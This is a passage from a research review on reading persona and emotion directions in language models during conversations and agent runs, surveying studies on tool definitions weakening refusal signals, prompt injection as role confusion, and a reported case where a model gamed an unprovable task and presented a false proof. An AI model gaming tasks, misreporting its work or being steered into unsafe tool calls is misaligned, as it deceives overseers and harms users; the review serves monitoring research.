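A projection is only comparable across settings if the direction tracks the same property in both. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a case where it does not. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions with an answer already filled in, and fitted a direction that separates true answers from false ones when no conversation precedes the question. They then measured, over a set of questions,

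margin = Σ (score of the true answer − score of the false answer)

A positive margin means that true answers lie further along the "factual" direction, and a negative one means that the order has reversed.

Telling the model that it was "opposite day", with two examples of reversed answers, was enough to turn the margin negative, so that false answers scored as more factual than true ones. That could simply show that the direction tracked which answer the model was supposed to give, so Lampinen and colleagues refitted it with opposite-day examples in the training data. The refitted direction scored true answers as more factual under that prompt, but it still reversed in longer conversations. After a discussion of the model's own consciousness, the margin turned negative for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" but stayed roughly the same for basic science questions. The model's accuracy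 also fell from 86.4% to 36.4% on the consciousness questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

The reversals seem to follow the role the model is playing. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories, which give the model no role to play, had much less effect. Steering along the same direction also sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

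Lampinen and colleagues used only a handful of conversations and no agent runs, and nobody has shown such a reversal for the Assistant Axis. Still, their result undermines the assumption that a direction extracted from short chats must represent the same thing after two hundred tool calls. It also suggests that stock questions could mislead anyone checking on an agent, because readings on general questions may stay stable while the model's representation of something specific to its task, such as whether its patch works, changes.

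### Why an unchanged reading is not proof of an unchanged persona

All the confounds so far can shift the activations even when the persona stays the same. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the opposite problem in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*. They studied three small chat models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B), using a scheme that scores supportive replies from 0 to 2 on each of three components of empathy: emotional warmth, understanding of the person's situation, and questions that invite them to say more. For each component, they found a direction by subtracting the average activation on 100 low-scoring replies from the average on 100 high-scoring ones. Steering along each direction at layer 15 raised the matching score in all three models, so the directions influence behaviour.

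They then changed the persona with a one-line prompt, such as "You are a cynical person". They compared the replies to 200 posts from people seeking support with replies under a baseline prompt, "You are a person". The cynical persona lowered the warmth score by as much as 0.74, over a third of the scale. But no persona changed the cosine similarity between the activations and the warmth direction by more than 0.055.

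A change of 0.055 is hard to judge by itself, because cosines with a single direction tend to be small in a space of thousands of dimensions. Ha and colleagues therefore steered the models along the warmth direction for comparison. In Llama and Mistral, this moved the score and the projection together, whereas persona prompts could move the score a lot and the projection little. In Qwen, direct steering barely moved the projection either, which weakens the evidence from the most striking result, Qwen's drop of 0.74.

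A second measurement does not depend on the warmth direction alone. For each persona, let *d* be the average change in activation that the prompt causes, and let *Q* hold three perpendicular unit vectors that span the three empathy directions. The share of the change that lies within those directions is

f = ‖Qᵀd‖² / ‖d‖²

Averaged over personas, *f* was between 2.6% and 3.1%, so about 97% of the squared shift lay outside the empathy directions the researchers had set out to measure. Three random directions would capture less than 0.1% on average if activations spread evenly in all dimensions, which they do not. The empathy directions thus capture far more of the shift than chance would. Five dimensions account for 27% to 30% of the remainder's variance, so the remainder is not just noise.

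*d* also includes the cynic's different choice of words and topics, so the 3% share does not show that 97% of the *empathy* lies outside these directions. Squaring also makes the share look smaller, since a shift with 3% of its squared length along some directions has about 17% of its length along them. Ha and colleagues computed their directions from the last token of each reply but projected averages over whole replies, and this mismatch may explain part of the gap.

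Still, a persona can change in ways that matter for behaviour while the projection onto a sensible, causally effective direction barely changes. The projection and the score moved together most clearly for the cynic, whose prompt names a trait close to what the direction measures. They mostly did not move together for occupations and social groups. An agent that becomes careless over a long task was not instructed to be careless, so it could easily resemble the occupation and social group personas.

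### A design that separates the harness from the task

The comparison needs a common scale first, because raw projections have different units in different models. Let *D* be the average reading for the default Assistant in chat, *R* the average for role-played characters in chat, and *A* the reading in the agent run. The normalised shift is

(D − A) / (D − R)

It is 0 if the agent reads like the default Assistant and 1 if it reads like the average role. It can also go below 0 or above 1.

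The following numbers are invented. The default Assistant in chat reads 10, the role average is 0 and the agent run reads 6. The normalised shift is (10 − 6) / (10 − 0), or 40% of the range. It would be tempting to report that the agent has gone 40% of the way towards some other character. But the researcher also gives the model the same task text in a plain chat, with the relevant files pasted into the message, and this reads 7. Calling that reading *T*, the shift splits into two parts:

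(D − A) / (D − R) = (D − T) / (D − R) + (T − A) / (D − R)

40% = 30% + 10%

The content of the task accounts for 30 points and the harness for 10. The content may also produce a different persona, but if so, it does that in chat too, so the agent setting is not the cause.

This split assumes that the two effects add up. The researcher can check this by putting the standard chat questions inside the harness. If the reading is 9, the harness lowers it by 1 for both the questions and the task, and the split is sound. If the reading is 5, the harness lowers it by 5 for the questions but only 1 for the task, so the size of the harness effect depends on which text is used.

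The 10 points still combine everything that a harness changes. Adding its parts one at a time shows which of them matters:

| Condition | What is new | Why the reading might fall without a new persona |
|---|---|---|
| Task text in plain chat | Subject matter | Technical vocabulary |
| Add system prompt and tool definitions, still ask for prose | Instructions and definitions | Structured text just before the reply |
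| Require tool calls | Output format | Code replaces prose in the average |
| Return results through tools instead of pasting them in | Tool outputs and turn structure | Logs and file contents between turns |
| Continue for many steps | Length and the agent's own earlier actions | The direction may work less well in long contexts |

The chat and agent prompts in each pair should differ as little as possible apart from the setting. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) takes its direction from 16 pairs of prompts with the same underlying task and matched style, length and topic, which differ only in whether the wording suggests a test or real use. For long coding sessions, *ContextEcho* (2026) compares session histories of equal length, and tests a persona reminder against a placebo with the same structure but no persona content.

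Researchers also have to decide whether to let the model write freely in each condition or replay one fixed transcript in both. If the model writes freely, the texts will differ, which will also change the activations. Replaying a transcript removes that difference, and Lampinen and colleagues found that replayed conversations changed representations much as the model's own did. But fixed text may also hide a change of persona, because much of a persona's effect is on word choice, so it is worth doing both. The wording of the output cannot explain a difference that persists on identical text, but researchers need the behavioural evidence to interpret a difference that appears only in free writing.

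Comparing the shift along the Assistant Axis with shifts along random directions tests whether it is specific to the persona. An agent run moves activations in many directions, so a drop along the axis means little if most other directions of the same length show equally large changes. Directions drawn evenly from the whole space are too weak a control because activations vary much more in some dimensions than in others, as Ha and colleagues note about their own baseline. A stricter control is to split the original chat answers into two random groups, subtract one group's average activation from the other's, and rescale the difference to the length of the axis. The resulting directions reflect how the model's activations vary but are built without persona labels.

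Removing known sources of irrelevant variation also helps. Sofroniew and colleagues found that factors unrelated to emotion sometimes affected their readings. They identified the main dimensions that explained half of the variance in activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, then removed those dimensions from every emotion vector. This reduced the fluctuation between tokens without changing the overall findings. For agents, the neutral text could be routine tool logs, but the procedure would also remove any part of the persona signal that shares those dimensions.

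Next, the researcher should extract the direction again in the agent format, by running tasks in the harness with neutral instructions and with instructions to play various roles, then subtracting as before. In the invented example, suppose the default agent scores 6 on the original chat axis and role-playing agents average −4. Both scores are 4 lower than in chat and the gap between them is still 10, which suggests that the format caused the shift. If the role-playing agents instead average 0, as the role-players did in chat, the default agent is closer to the other characters than the chat Assistant was. A real change of persona would produce this result, but a direction that had become less sensitive could also produce it.

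The new direction cannot replace the old one because it takes the agent's default as its Assistant end. An agent whose default had already changed would therefore look normal on it. The new direction is also hard to build, since a judge has to confirm that the model really played each role. A model playing a pirate prints a file with the same command as any other model, so the judge would have to rely on the reasoning and the closing message.

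Finally, each reading needs a measure of behaviour from the same run, such as whether the agent admits a guess or reports a failed test. The unit of comparison should be the task, because the thousands of tokens in one trajectory are not independent observations. If the projection falls but behaviour stays the same across many tasks, format is the more likely explanation. A change in behaviour without a change in the projection may lie outside the measured direction, or the model may have kept the same persona but be performing worse in a long context. Where possible, the measure should capture what the agent does rather than how it sounds, because steering a model towards forgiveness in Sun and Zhang's games could make its prose more forgiving but its payments smaller.

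## Experiments that vary the system prompt, the harness text or the tool outputs

The most direct test would add the parts of a harness to a plain chat one at a time and measure the model's activations along a persona direction after each step. A limited search found no study that does this with either tool definitions or tool outputs. Some existing experiments change the persona or the task in a prompt and measure how the activations shift, but give the model no tools. Others add tool definitions but measure a direction for refusing harmful requests, which is only one part of the Assistant's character.

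### A persona and a task in one prompt

A harness usually contains instructions about both who the model is and what it should do. If each instruction shifts the activations by the same amount regardless of the other, a researcher can measure the two shifts separately and add them. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, tested whether this holds in three small chat models: Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Qwen-2.5-3B.

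For each persona and task, Xu compared four prompts. One had a neutral persona ("a thoughtful person") and a neutral task, two changed only the persona or only the task, and the last changed both. Each shift Δ is the difference from the neutral prompt at the same layer and token, and

interaction = Δ(both) − Δ(persona) − Δ(task)

If the interaction is zero, the shifts add up. One set of prompts combined four famous characters, such as Warren Buffett and Yoda, with three tasks. A larger set combined eight occupations, each described at some length, with six tasks, such as reviewing a software design.

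The sum of the persona and task shifts pointed in roughly the same direction as the actual combined shift. At layer 14 of Gemma, on the smaller set, the cosine similarity between them was 0.874 at the last token of the prompt and 0.935 at the first token of the reply. On the larger set, these values were 0.818 and 0.875. The persona and task shifts had cosine similarities with each other of only 0.171 and 0.234 there, so the sum did not fit merely because both shifts pointed the same way. But a cosine of 0.874 still means that the interaction, the difference between the combined shift and the sum, is at least 49% as long as the combined shift. Xu did not measure whether any of the interaction lies along a persona direction. If some does, the reading for a role and a task together will differ from the sum of the separate readings.

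Xu also replaced the activation at one token and layer with the sum, and used KL divergence to compare the model's predictions for the next ten tokens with its original ones. KL divergence is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical and grows the more they differ. At the last prompt token in Gemma, on the smaller set, the median rose from 0.0004 at layer 6 to 0.033 at layer 10, 0.371 at layer 14 and 1.371 at layer 18. The rise was smaller in the Qwen models. The sum is therefore a good substitute for the activation in the early layers but a worse one later, and researchers mostly read persona directions from the middle layers onward.

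Even the low values are weaker evidence than they seem, because the persona text stayed in the prompt, where the model could reread it. This shows in the model's writing. Xu had Gemma write 80 tokens for each of 24 combinations and searched the text for words typical of the persona, such as "scalability" for an engineer.

| Condition | Outputs with a typical word |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, no intervention | 16 of 24 |
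| Sum substituted at the last prompt token | 14 of 24 |
| Persona shift subtracted at the last prompt token | 15 of 24 |
| Persona text deleted from the prompt | 1 of 24 |

Subtracting the persona shift did no more damage than substituting the sum. This one activation hardly affects the next 80 tokens, so the sum's success there proves little. The reverse test also failed. When Xu deleted the persona text and inserted the precomputed sum, the median divergence from the original predictions fell only from 3.05 to 2.84. Inserting the true activation from the full prompt lowered it to 2.64, and inserting the sum at nine layers at once did not help.

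Xu concludes that the model gets the persona mainly by attending back to the tokens that describe it. Beckmann and Butlin's experiment supports this, since editing the stored vectors for a model's past tokens changed who it claimed to be. When a harness supplies both a role and a task, a researcher can therefore reasonably estimate the role's effect at the start of a reply by subtracting the result of a run with the task alone, provided they also check whether the role and task interact. That single measurement may not represent the persona for the whole turn. The tests also used single English prompts without tools, so they don't show what happens when thousands of tokens of file contents separate the role description from the reply.

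Prompts also shifted projections along a single named trait in Sun and Zhang's games. The projections varied by game as well, and were higher in games where altruistic prefixes produced more altruistic answers. Two agent runs with the same system prompt could likewise differ because of their tasks.

When Sun and Zhang steered the model, its stated reasons and its choices diverged. This result doesn't show that a system prompt alone would have the same effect.

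A harness may describe other parties, such as a hostile user or a rival agent, as well as the model itself. Sun and Zhang built a second vector for how altruistic the model expects *others* to be. Steering along it changed the model's predictions about the other player more than steering along the vector for the model's own altruism did. The model seems to represent its own altruism partly separately from that of others. Because the separation is only partial, a system prompt that warns of selfish users might lower the reading for the model's own altruism without making the model more selfish.

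### An agent's identity document

Some harnesses load a file that describes who the agent is, and keep it across sessions. Developers edit these files often, so it matters whether the model's activations depend on the file's meaning or its exact wording. *Identity as Attractor* (Vasilenko, 2026) tested this with the file for an agent called YAR, which has 609 words, mostly in Russian, on the agent's drives, memory, way of reasoning and commands. The test also used seven paraphrases of this file, and seven files of similar length and layout for other agents, including a financial analyst and a fitness coach.

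Vasilenko ran each file through Llama 3.1 8B once, averaged the activations over all the file's tokens at layers 8, 16 and 24, and compared files by cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity). At layer 16, the average distance was 0.0121 among the eight versions of the YAR file and 0.0329 between those versions and the other agents' files. The pattern was the same at the other two layers and in Gemma 2 9B. Three further files that kept YAR's headings and command names but described a different agent were also well separated from the YAR group. In Llama, shared structure accounted for only about 15% of the original gap.

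The averages therefore mostly reflect a file's content, which includes more than an identity. The other agents work in finance, medicine or law, and their files use the vocabulary of those fields. Paraphrases of the financial analyst's file also clustered, with an average distance of 0.0144 at layer 16, and Vasilenko accepts that this clustering is a general property of language models. The YAR versions were somewhat closer together, but the YAR file is also about four times as long as the analyst's. The very small p-values (down to 10⁻³⁶) overstate the certainty, because all 84 distances in the main test come from 15 documents.

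Another of Vasilenko's experiments measured the distance between various inputs and the average YAR file at layer 24 of Llama. The distance was 0.762 for a neutral prompt, 0.268 for a scientific paper about the YAR experiment, and 0.006 for the YAR file itself. By Vasilenko's calculation, reading about the agent covers 65% of the distance between the neutral prompt and the file. But an unrelated paper on protein folding was at 0.347, which covers 55% by the same calculation. Most of the movement therefore comes from processing a long document of any kind.

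The separation also disappeared when Vasilenko used only the last token of each file, the position closest to where a reply would begin. At layer 8, the average distance was 0.234 among the YAR versions and 0.238 between them and the others. Vasilenko explains that the last token represents what is likely to come next, not the document as a whole. That is plausible, since the files end in different sentences. Xu did find persona shifts at the last prompt token, but by comparing prompts with identical task text. The last-token result in *Identity as Attractor* therefore doesn't rule out an effect on the agent's replies. The averages over the file aren't evidence of one either, because they describe how the model reads the file, not how it writes afterwards.

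Vasilenko ran a small steering test to try to connect the two. The steering direction was YAR's average activation at layer 24 minus the other agents' average. Vasilenko added this direction to Llama's activations while the model answered five questions, such as "What do you remember from past conversations?", with no system prompt. A keyword count scored each answer from 0 to 5 for resemblance to YAR.

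| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| No file, no steering | 1.40 |
| Steering strength 5 | 1.80 |
| Steering strength 10 | 1.40 |
| Steering strength 15 | 0.80 |
| Steering strength 20 | 0.40 |
| Full identity file | 2.00 |

The gain at strength 5 was two points in total across the five answers, and the score for remembering past sessions rose by the same amount. Vasilenko calls the test exploratory, and even the full file barely changed the score. The Gemma version was inconclusive. Gemma's chat format has no system role, so the file went into the user's message, and the model scored 0.80, below its baseline of 1.20.

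*Is this machine playing?* (2026) removed such a file from five Claude Code agents and observed no clear change in their range of activities, but did not record their activations.

### Questions about agent work

Researchers can also keep the setting fixed and ask the model about agent work. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) built persona vectors for 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Nine of the traits were "agentic": resourceful, opportunistic, context-aware, adaptable, collaborative, autonomous, goal-oriented, curious and ethical. For each trait, they steered the model at several layers and strengths, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100.

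Zeng and colleagues called a trait "natural" if the unsteered model averaged at least 70 and the strongest steering added no more than 10 points. All nine agentic traits met this definition in both models. Steering raised the scores for agentic traits by an average of 3.78 points in Qwen3-8B and 2.42 in gpt-oss-20b. For 19 general traits, such as sarcasm and sycophancy, the average increases were 21.36 and 11.30 points, respectively. They take this to mean that agentic behaviour is part of how the models operate by default.

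The evidence about agents is much weaker than the label suggests, because the model received one question and had no tools. In a typical item, the deadline is close, a teammate agent has stopped because the instructions are ambiguous, and the question is "How would you proceed?". A model can describe a resourceful plan without carrying it out. The small gains are also partly due to a ceiling effect, since a trait that already scores 90 can gain at most 10 points.

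The classification is based on judged answers, not projections, and gpt-oss-20b was the judge even for its own answers. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the persona vectors with random vectors of the same length. The audit does provide a chat baseline. If a model scores above 70 for "ethical" when it describes agent work, a much lower score inside a harness would point to an effect of the setting. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* did not test models inside a harness.

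### Tool definitions and the refusal direction

The experiments that add tools measure refusal. A refusal direction is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on benign ones. Arditi and colleagues found earlier that adding such a direction makes chat models refuse harmless requests and removing it suppresses refusal.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closest to the stepwise design in *Tool Specifications Matter*. They took 400 harmful requests from a benchmark of tool use and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 turn each into a benign request with as few changes as possible. They computed a refusal direction for each of three open models from 70% of the pairs, presented as plain chat. They then kept each direction fixed and scored the remaining requests against it at the last input token, while adding one part of the harness after another.

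The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request has a higher reading than a randomly chosen benign one. A value of 0.5 means chance performance and 1 means perfect separation.

| Input | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| + role description | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| + instructions for using tools | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
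| + tool definitions | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Same, definitions rewritten as plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Same, definitions filled with invented words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |
| Plain chat padded to the full length | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |

Adding the tool definitions, the last step, caused the largest drop in every model, about 0.10 on average. Pan and colleagues put the average at 0.136, but that is the whole drop from plain chat to the complete harness, and the instructions for using tools account for most of the rest. The parts were always added in the same order, so the definitions might have a different effect on their own. Length explains little of the drop, since padded chats scored higher than the complete harness in all three models.

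The last four rows show that the layout of the tool definitions reduced the separation more than the knowledge that tools were available. Tool definitions normally come in JSON, a format of nested brackets and labelled fields. When Pan and colleagues rewrote them as plain text with the same tool names and explanations, most of the separation returned. Most of it did not return when they kept the JSON and replaced the meaningful words with invented ones.

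An AUROC measures how well readings separate two groups, not whether the readings fall overall. Pan and colleagues also examined Llama's readings directly, on the first token of the reply, and found that JSON lowered the readings for harmful requests towards those for benign ones. The complete harness also cut Llama's refusals of harmful requests from 58% to 3%. In a separate test, subtracting the average shift that JSON causes raised refusals from 5% to 47.5%, although doubling the strength of the subtraction made 77.5% of outputs malformed. This suggests that the shift contributes to the unsafe calls, but the test did not include a random direction for comparison.

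Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, studied five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each with one version for plain chat and others for a model with tools. They used fixed rules to judge whether a tool call was unsafe, for instance because it asked for protected patient data. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3 14B) led to an unsafe call when tools were available. A system prompt with safety reminders reduced this share in every model. In Gemma 3 27B it fell from 25% under a neutral prompt to 3%, but in Qwen3 14B it was still 39%.

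The refusal reading, taken just before the model answered, was lower with tools in four of the five models. The drop was moderate, at about 20% of the gap between harmful and benign requests in chat for Mistral and 16% for Gemma, so most of the signal remained.

Llama 3.1 70B was the exception, with practically no drop, but the chat direction may have failed to capture a change in that model. When Gupta and colleagues extracted the direction again from prompts with tools, its cosine similarity with the chat direction was only 0.21 in Llama, compared with 0.74 to 0.80 in Qwen, Mistral and Gemma.

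Within each model, lower readings predicted unsafe calls fairly well (AUROC 0.76 to 0.86). To test whether the drop caused those calls, Gupta and colleagues set the projection in the tool condition back to its value in the matching chat. This prevented 13% of the unsafe calls in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen, 34% in Command R and 90% in Gemma, though in Gemma only about 40 of 300 prompts had led to an unsafe call. The models mostly avoided unsafe calls by making no call. Of the calls they still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe, so the direction affects whether a model acts more than how safely it acts.

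*Behavior Beyond Text* deserves less weight than *Tool Specifications Matter* on what tools do to the activations, for two reasons. First, its prompts for the tool condition named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting, whereas *Tool Specifications Matter* kept the user's request identical. Second, the direction did not always have the effect its name implies. Removing it should make a model refuse less, but it raised refusals from 78% to 94% in Qwen and, in a corrected version of the same test, from 66% to 100% in Gemma.

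Pan and colleagues suggest that the refusal signal weakens because training on tool use teaches models to associate JSON definitions with making calls. Their results fit this explanation better than a broader change of persona. The role description, the part of the harness most like a persona instruction, had almost no effect, while definitions made of invented words had nearly the full effect, and it is hard to see what those words could reveal about the speaker's character. The weaker signal could still be a symptom of a change of persona, because refusing harmful requests is part of the Assistant's character, and Lu and colleagues found more harmful answers further from the Assistant on their axis. The JSON layout itself might make a refusing Assistant seem less likely. Repeating the seven conditions while measuring the Assistant Axis instead of the refusal direction would help to decide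 between the two explanations.

### How models represent the source of a text

Neither of these activation experiments returned the result of a tool call to the model. The effect of tool outputs on a persona reading may depend on which role the model attributes them to. To measure this, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) placed the same ordinary web text inside the markers for five roles (system, user, the model's own reasoning, its reply, and tool output) and trained a probe at each layer to tell the roles apart. Because the text was the same in every role, the probes could learn only the effect of the markers.

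The probes, when applied to other text, showed that models do not rely on the markers alone. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* found that a model represents these instructions as coming from the role they imitate, so text that sounds like a user's request resembles a user message internally even inside a tool output. The text's style, its position, or an explicit statement that what follows comes from the user can cause this.

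*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) used similar probes to detect injections. It trained them on 630 web documents and validated them on 70 more, at layer 20 of a Qwen model and layer 16 of a Gemma model, then used them to measure how closely untrusted text resembled a system message. The AUROCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.82, which is better than chance but not reliable. The untrusted text was in user messages, not tool results, and the paper describes this use of the probes as exploratory.

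These probes identify a speaker's role, not a character, but the two could interact in an agent run. Suppose an agent opens the log of an earlier session in which another agent skipped its tests. If the model represents the log as a tool output, it would attribute the carelessness to the other agent. If the log's reasoning and commands look so much like the model's own that it represents them as its own earlier turns, it could treat them as evidence that the Assistant is careless. Researchers could test this conjecture with the method behind the role probes, by placing the same log in a user message, in a tool result and in the model's own earlier turns, and measuring the model's position on the Assistant Axis at the marker that opens the next reply.

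## Activation readings across conversations and agent runs

The experiments with harness text and tool definitions mostly took a single reading, near the start of the model's answer. In an agent run, a persona that is intact at the first tool call could be gone by the hundredth, and detecting that requires readings at many points. The most thorough study with repeated readings covered conversations rather than agent runs.

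### Drift by topic in conversation

Lu and colleagues had a second language model play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, talk resembling therapy, and philosophical discussion of AI. For each kind, they described five users and gave each user 20 topics, which made 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. To check that the result did not depend on one simulator, they used three different models as the user. At each turn, they measured where the replies fell on the Assistant Axis.

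In coding and writing conversations, the readings drifted slightly but stayed in the Assistant's usual range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they moved far towards the other end of the axis. This gap between topics appeared in all nine combinations of the three target models and three simulated users. Some conversations ended early, so the later averages cover fewer of them, but that could hardly explain such a consistent gap.

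Lu and colleagues then grouped the user messages by meaning. The replies closest to the Assistant followed bounded tasks, technical questions, how-to questions and requests to edit a draft. The replies furthest from it followed messages in which users pressed the model to reflect on its own nature or describe its experiences, asked for writing in a particular voice, or disclosed emotional distress.

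In Lu and colleagues' regressions, the latest message predicted the next reply's position well but its change since the previous reply poorly. They conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before. The regressions don't quite establish this, because they used only the message as a predictor and never tested the earlier position against it. The messages also came from all four domains. If therapy replies always read about 4 and coding replies about 9, with small random changes from one reply to the next, a message's topic would predict the position very well and the changes not at all, whether or not the history mattered.

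This difference affects how quickly an agent might recover from drift. If the latest input sets the position, one ordinary tool result could bring the agent back. If the effects of earlier inputs accumulate, as the persona selection model implies, recovery should take longer. One of Lu and colleagues' case studies suggests a gradual return. They told Qwen 3 32B to play a broker who helps with insider trading, and its projection dropped as it began to comply. Questions about the broker's background lowered the projection further, while requests for explanations raised it. After enough explanations, the projection was back in the Assistant's range. Qwen, which had consistently complied before, then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. It still complied in the other half, so a projection in the normal range did not guarantee the Assistant's usual behavior.

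The evidence that low readings precede harm comes mainly from conversations in which the model was told to play a role. In Lu and colleagues' two-turn conversations, the first reply's projection accounted for 15% to 27% of the variance in the rate of harmful answers. Only a few case studies link uninstructed drift to harm. In one, Llama's projection fell slowly as a simulated user became attached to the model and withdrew from other people, and the model eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

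### From coding chats to coding agents

Coding conversations drifted little, but this does not show whether a coding agent would drift. The models had no system prompt and no tools, so none of their code ran and no error messages came back. A simulated person wrote every new input. The conversations were also short, at fifteen turns, compared with a task that takes hundreds of tool calls. *ContextEcho* uses long coding sessions, but it measures drift in behaviour rather than activations.

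If bounded technical requests keep a model near the Assistant, ordinary agent work might do the same, because it consists almost entirely of such requests. But most of an agent's input comes from tools, and a file listing may not affect the model as a person's request does. The high readings in coding chats may also come partly from technical prose, because the roles at the Assistant end of the axis include analysts and reviewers, who write in a similar style. An agent that had become reckless could then still have a high reading because it was writing about code.

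### Persona readings along a reasoning trace

Agents usually reason between tool calls, which the models in the conversation study did not do. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) took persona readings at every token while four open models reasoned through multiple-choice questions. All the models except Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had training in long reasoning.

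Herrmann and colleagues took their eight personas from a theory of how people solve mathematical problems: interpreter, analyst, planner, solver, explorer, verifier, monitor and arbiter. They extracted a persona vector for each in the usual way. On average, the interpreter direction was most prominent at the start of a response, and the arbiter direction, which represents committing to an answer, was most prominent at the end.

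Herrmann and colleagues tested whether the readings matched the text by having another language model label each paragraph with one of the eight personas. For each paragraph, they ranked the personas by their readings and scored the ranking by the reciprocal of the labelled persona's rank, so it scored 1 if that persona came first, 0.5 if it came second, and so on. A random ranking averages 0.34. They also compared the readings with a ranking that ignores the activations and always orders the personas by how common their labels are.

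| Model | Score from label frequency | Score from persona readings | Accuracy without steering | Accuracy with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.59 | 0.35 | 63.3% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.50 | 0.51 | 62.3% | 64.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.49 | 0.54 | 53.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 0.51 | 0.47 | 44.4% | 48.8% |

The readings beat the frequency ranking in only two models, and in Qwen they were barely better than chance. This is partly because of the labels, since one paragraph can include exploring, solving and checking. The eight directions also overlap heavily, amounting to between 1.9 and 3.7 separate dimensions by one measure of independence.

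The readings predicted whether the final answer would be correct. In the DeepSeek model, the most informative sign was a high monitor reading at the last step, and a model that was still checking itself at the end was more often wrong. But projections on random directions predicted correctness about as well, so there is no reason to attribute the prediction to the personas. Herrmann and colleagues also steered the models towards or away from each persona that had predicted correctness, in the paragraph where it had done so. As the last two columns show, this improved three models' scores slightly to moderately but lowered Phi-4's by more than 14 points.

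These personas are stages of work more than characters. A person who reads a problem and then commits to an answer is still the same person, though the corresponding readings would change just as Herrmann and colleagues report. The same problem will arise when measuring character traits in agents. Planning probably involves more cautious language than carrying out a plan, so a reading for caution could fall when the agent starts carrying out its plan, even if its character hasn't changed. A fair comparison has to match the stage of the task as well as its content.

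### Emotion directions are not persona directions

Much of the work on internal readings in agents concerns emotions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company released only to selected partners, uses two kinds of direction, emotion vectors and persona vectors. The emotion vectors come from stories about characters who feel a given emotion, while the persona vectors come from a model following instructions to act with different personalities.

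An emotion direction tracks whichever emotion the text involves at that moment, even a user's or a fictional character's, while a persona direction is meant to track what kind of character is writing. A careful engineer can be frustrated by a failing test and remain careful. A rise in frustration during an agent run is therefore not evidence of a new persona, though the frustration could still affect what the agent does next.

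*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) recounts a case from the system card in which the model tried to prove something that had no proof. The reading for desperation rose during the honest attempts and fell when the model settled on a trivial way to satisfy the question. It rose again briefly when the model doubted that this would work. Readings for hope and satisfaction then climbed as the model confidently presented its incorrect proof.

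Something like desperation may drive the model to cheat. Peiris suggests another explanation, that the model is representing its situation, first that it has no way forward and then that it has found one. People describe such situations in emotional words, so the emotion direction responds to them. If so, the reading and the cheating both result from the situation, and neither causes the other.

Peiris summarises earlier work by Sofroniew and colleagues, in which steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards desperation made it more likely to game its task, with no visible sign of desperation in its writing. Steering it away from calm also made gaming more likely, but the writing became agitated, with capitalised outbursts and open statements of the intent to cheat. Peiris argues that if desperation were the cause, increasing it should have made the writing look desperate. This is not convincing, because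 an internal state can change what a model does without changing how it sounds. Sun and Zhang found a similar split between words and payments in their economic games.

The steering result shows that the direction influences behavior, but not that "desperation" is the right name for what it represents. The same doubt applies to persona vectors. A vector called "cautious" may track a cautious character, or a situation in which anyone would be cautious. To decide between the explanations, Peiris suggests checking whether features linked to cheating become active before the desperation reading rises. If they do, desperation probably does not start the process.

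### Steering emotions in small agents

Two groups have steered emotion directions in agents small enough to run many times. Neither tracked the agent's own emotion readings through a task, so their results are evidence about what the directions do but not about whether an agent's internal state drifts.

Mayoral-Vilches, Osuna and Cornago (2026), in *The Psychology of an AI Hacker*, used a 4-billion-parameter model specialised for computer security. Following Sofroniew and colleagues' method, they built directions for 171 emotions from about 61,000 short stories the model had written. The agent then worked on 40 security puzzles, split into 171 smaller questions with exact answers, with at most five steps per question. The unsteered agent solved about 16% of them. Most conditions in the table had ten full runs, and changes are in percentage points relative to the unsteered agent.

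| Steering | Change in questions solved | Does the 95% interval include zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Towards calm | +2.1 | Yes |
| Towards desperate | +2.0 | Yes |
| Towards serene | +1.6 | Yes |
| Towards docile (a placebo) | −0.7 | Yes |
| A blend meant to resemble an aggressive hacker | −2.7 | No |
| Calm, desperate or serene, chosen anew at each request | +4.2 | No |
| Away from calm, at an earlier layer (three runs) | −11.2 | No |

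Steering towards any one emotion had at most a small benefit. Steering towards calm gained 6.4 points in the first run, but the gain shrank as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added runs, so the results of the many conditions they tried only once deserve little weight. The calm and desperate directions are partly opposed (their cosine similarity is −0.41), yet steering towards either helped equally, which is hard to explain if the names describe how the directions affect the agent's work.

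The policy that chose an emotion at each request did best. But it ran on a different host machine from the unsteered runs, and its advantage of about 2 points over steady calm could be due to chance. The large loss from steering away from calm might mean that composure is essential to the agent, or that a strong push in any direction at that layer disrupts the model. Testing a random direction of the same strength at the same layer would help distinguish between these explanations.

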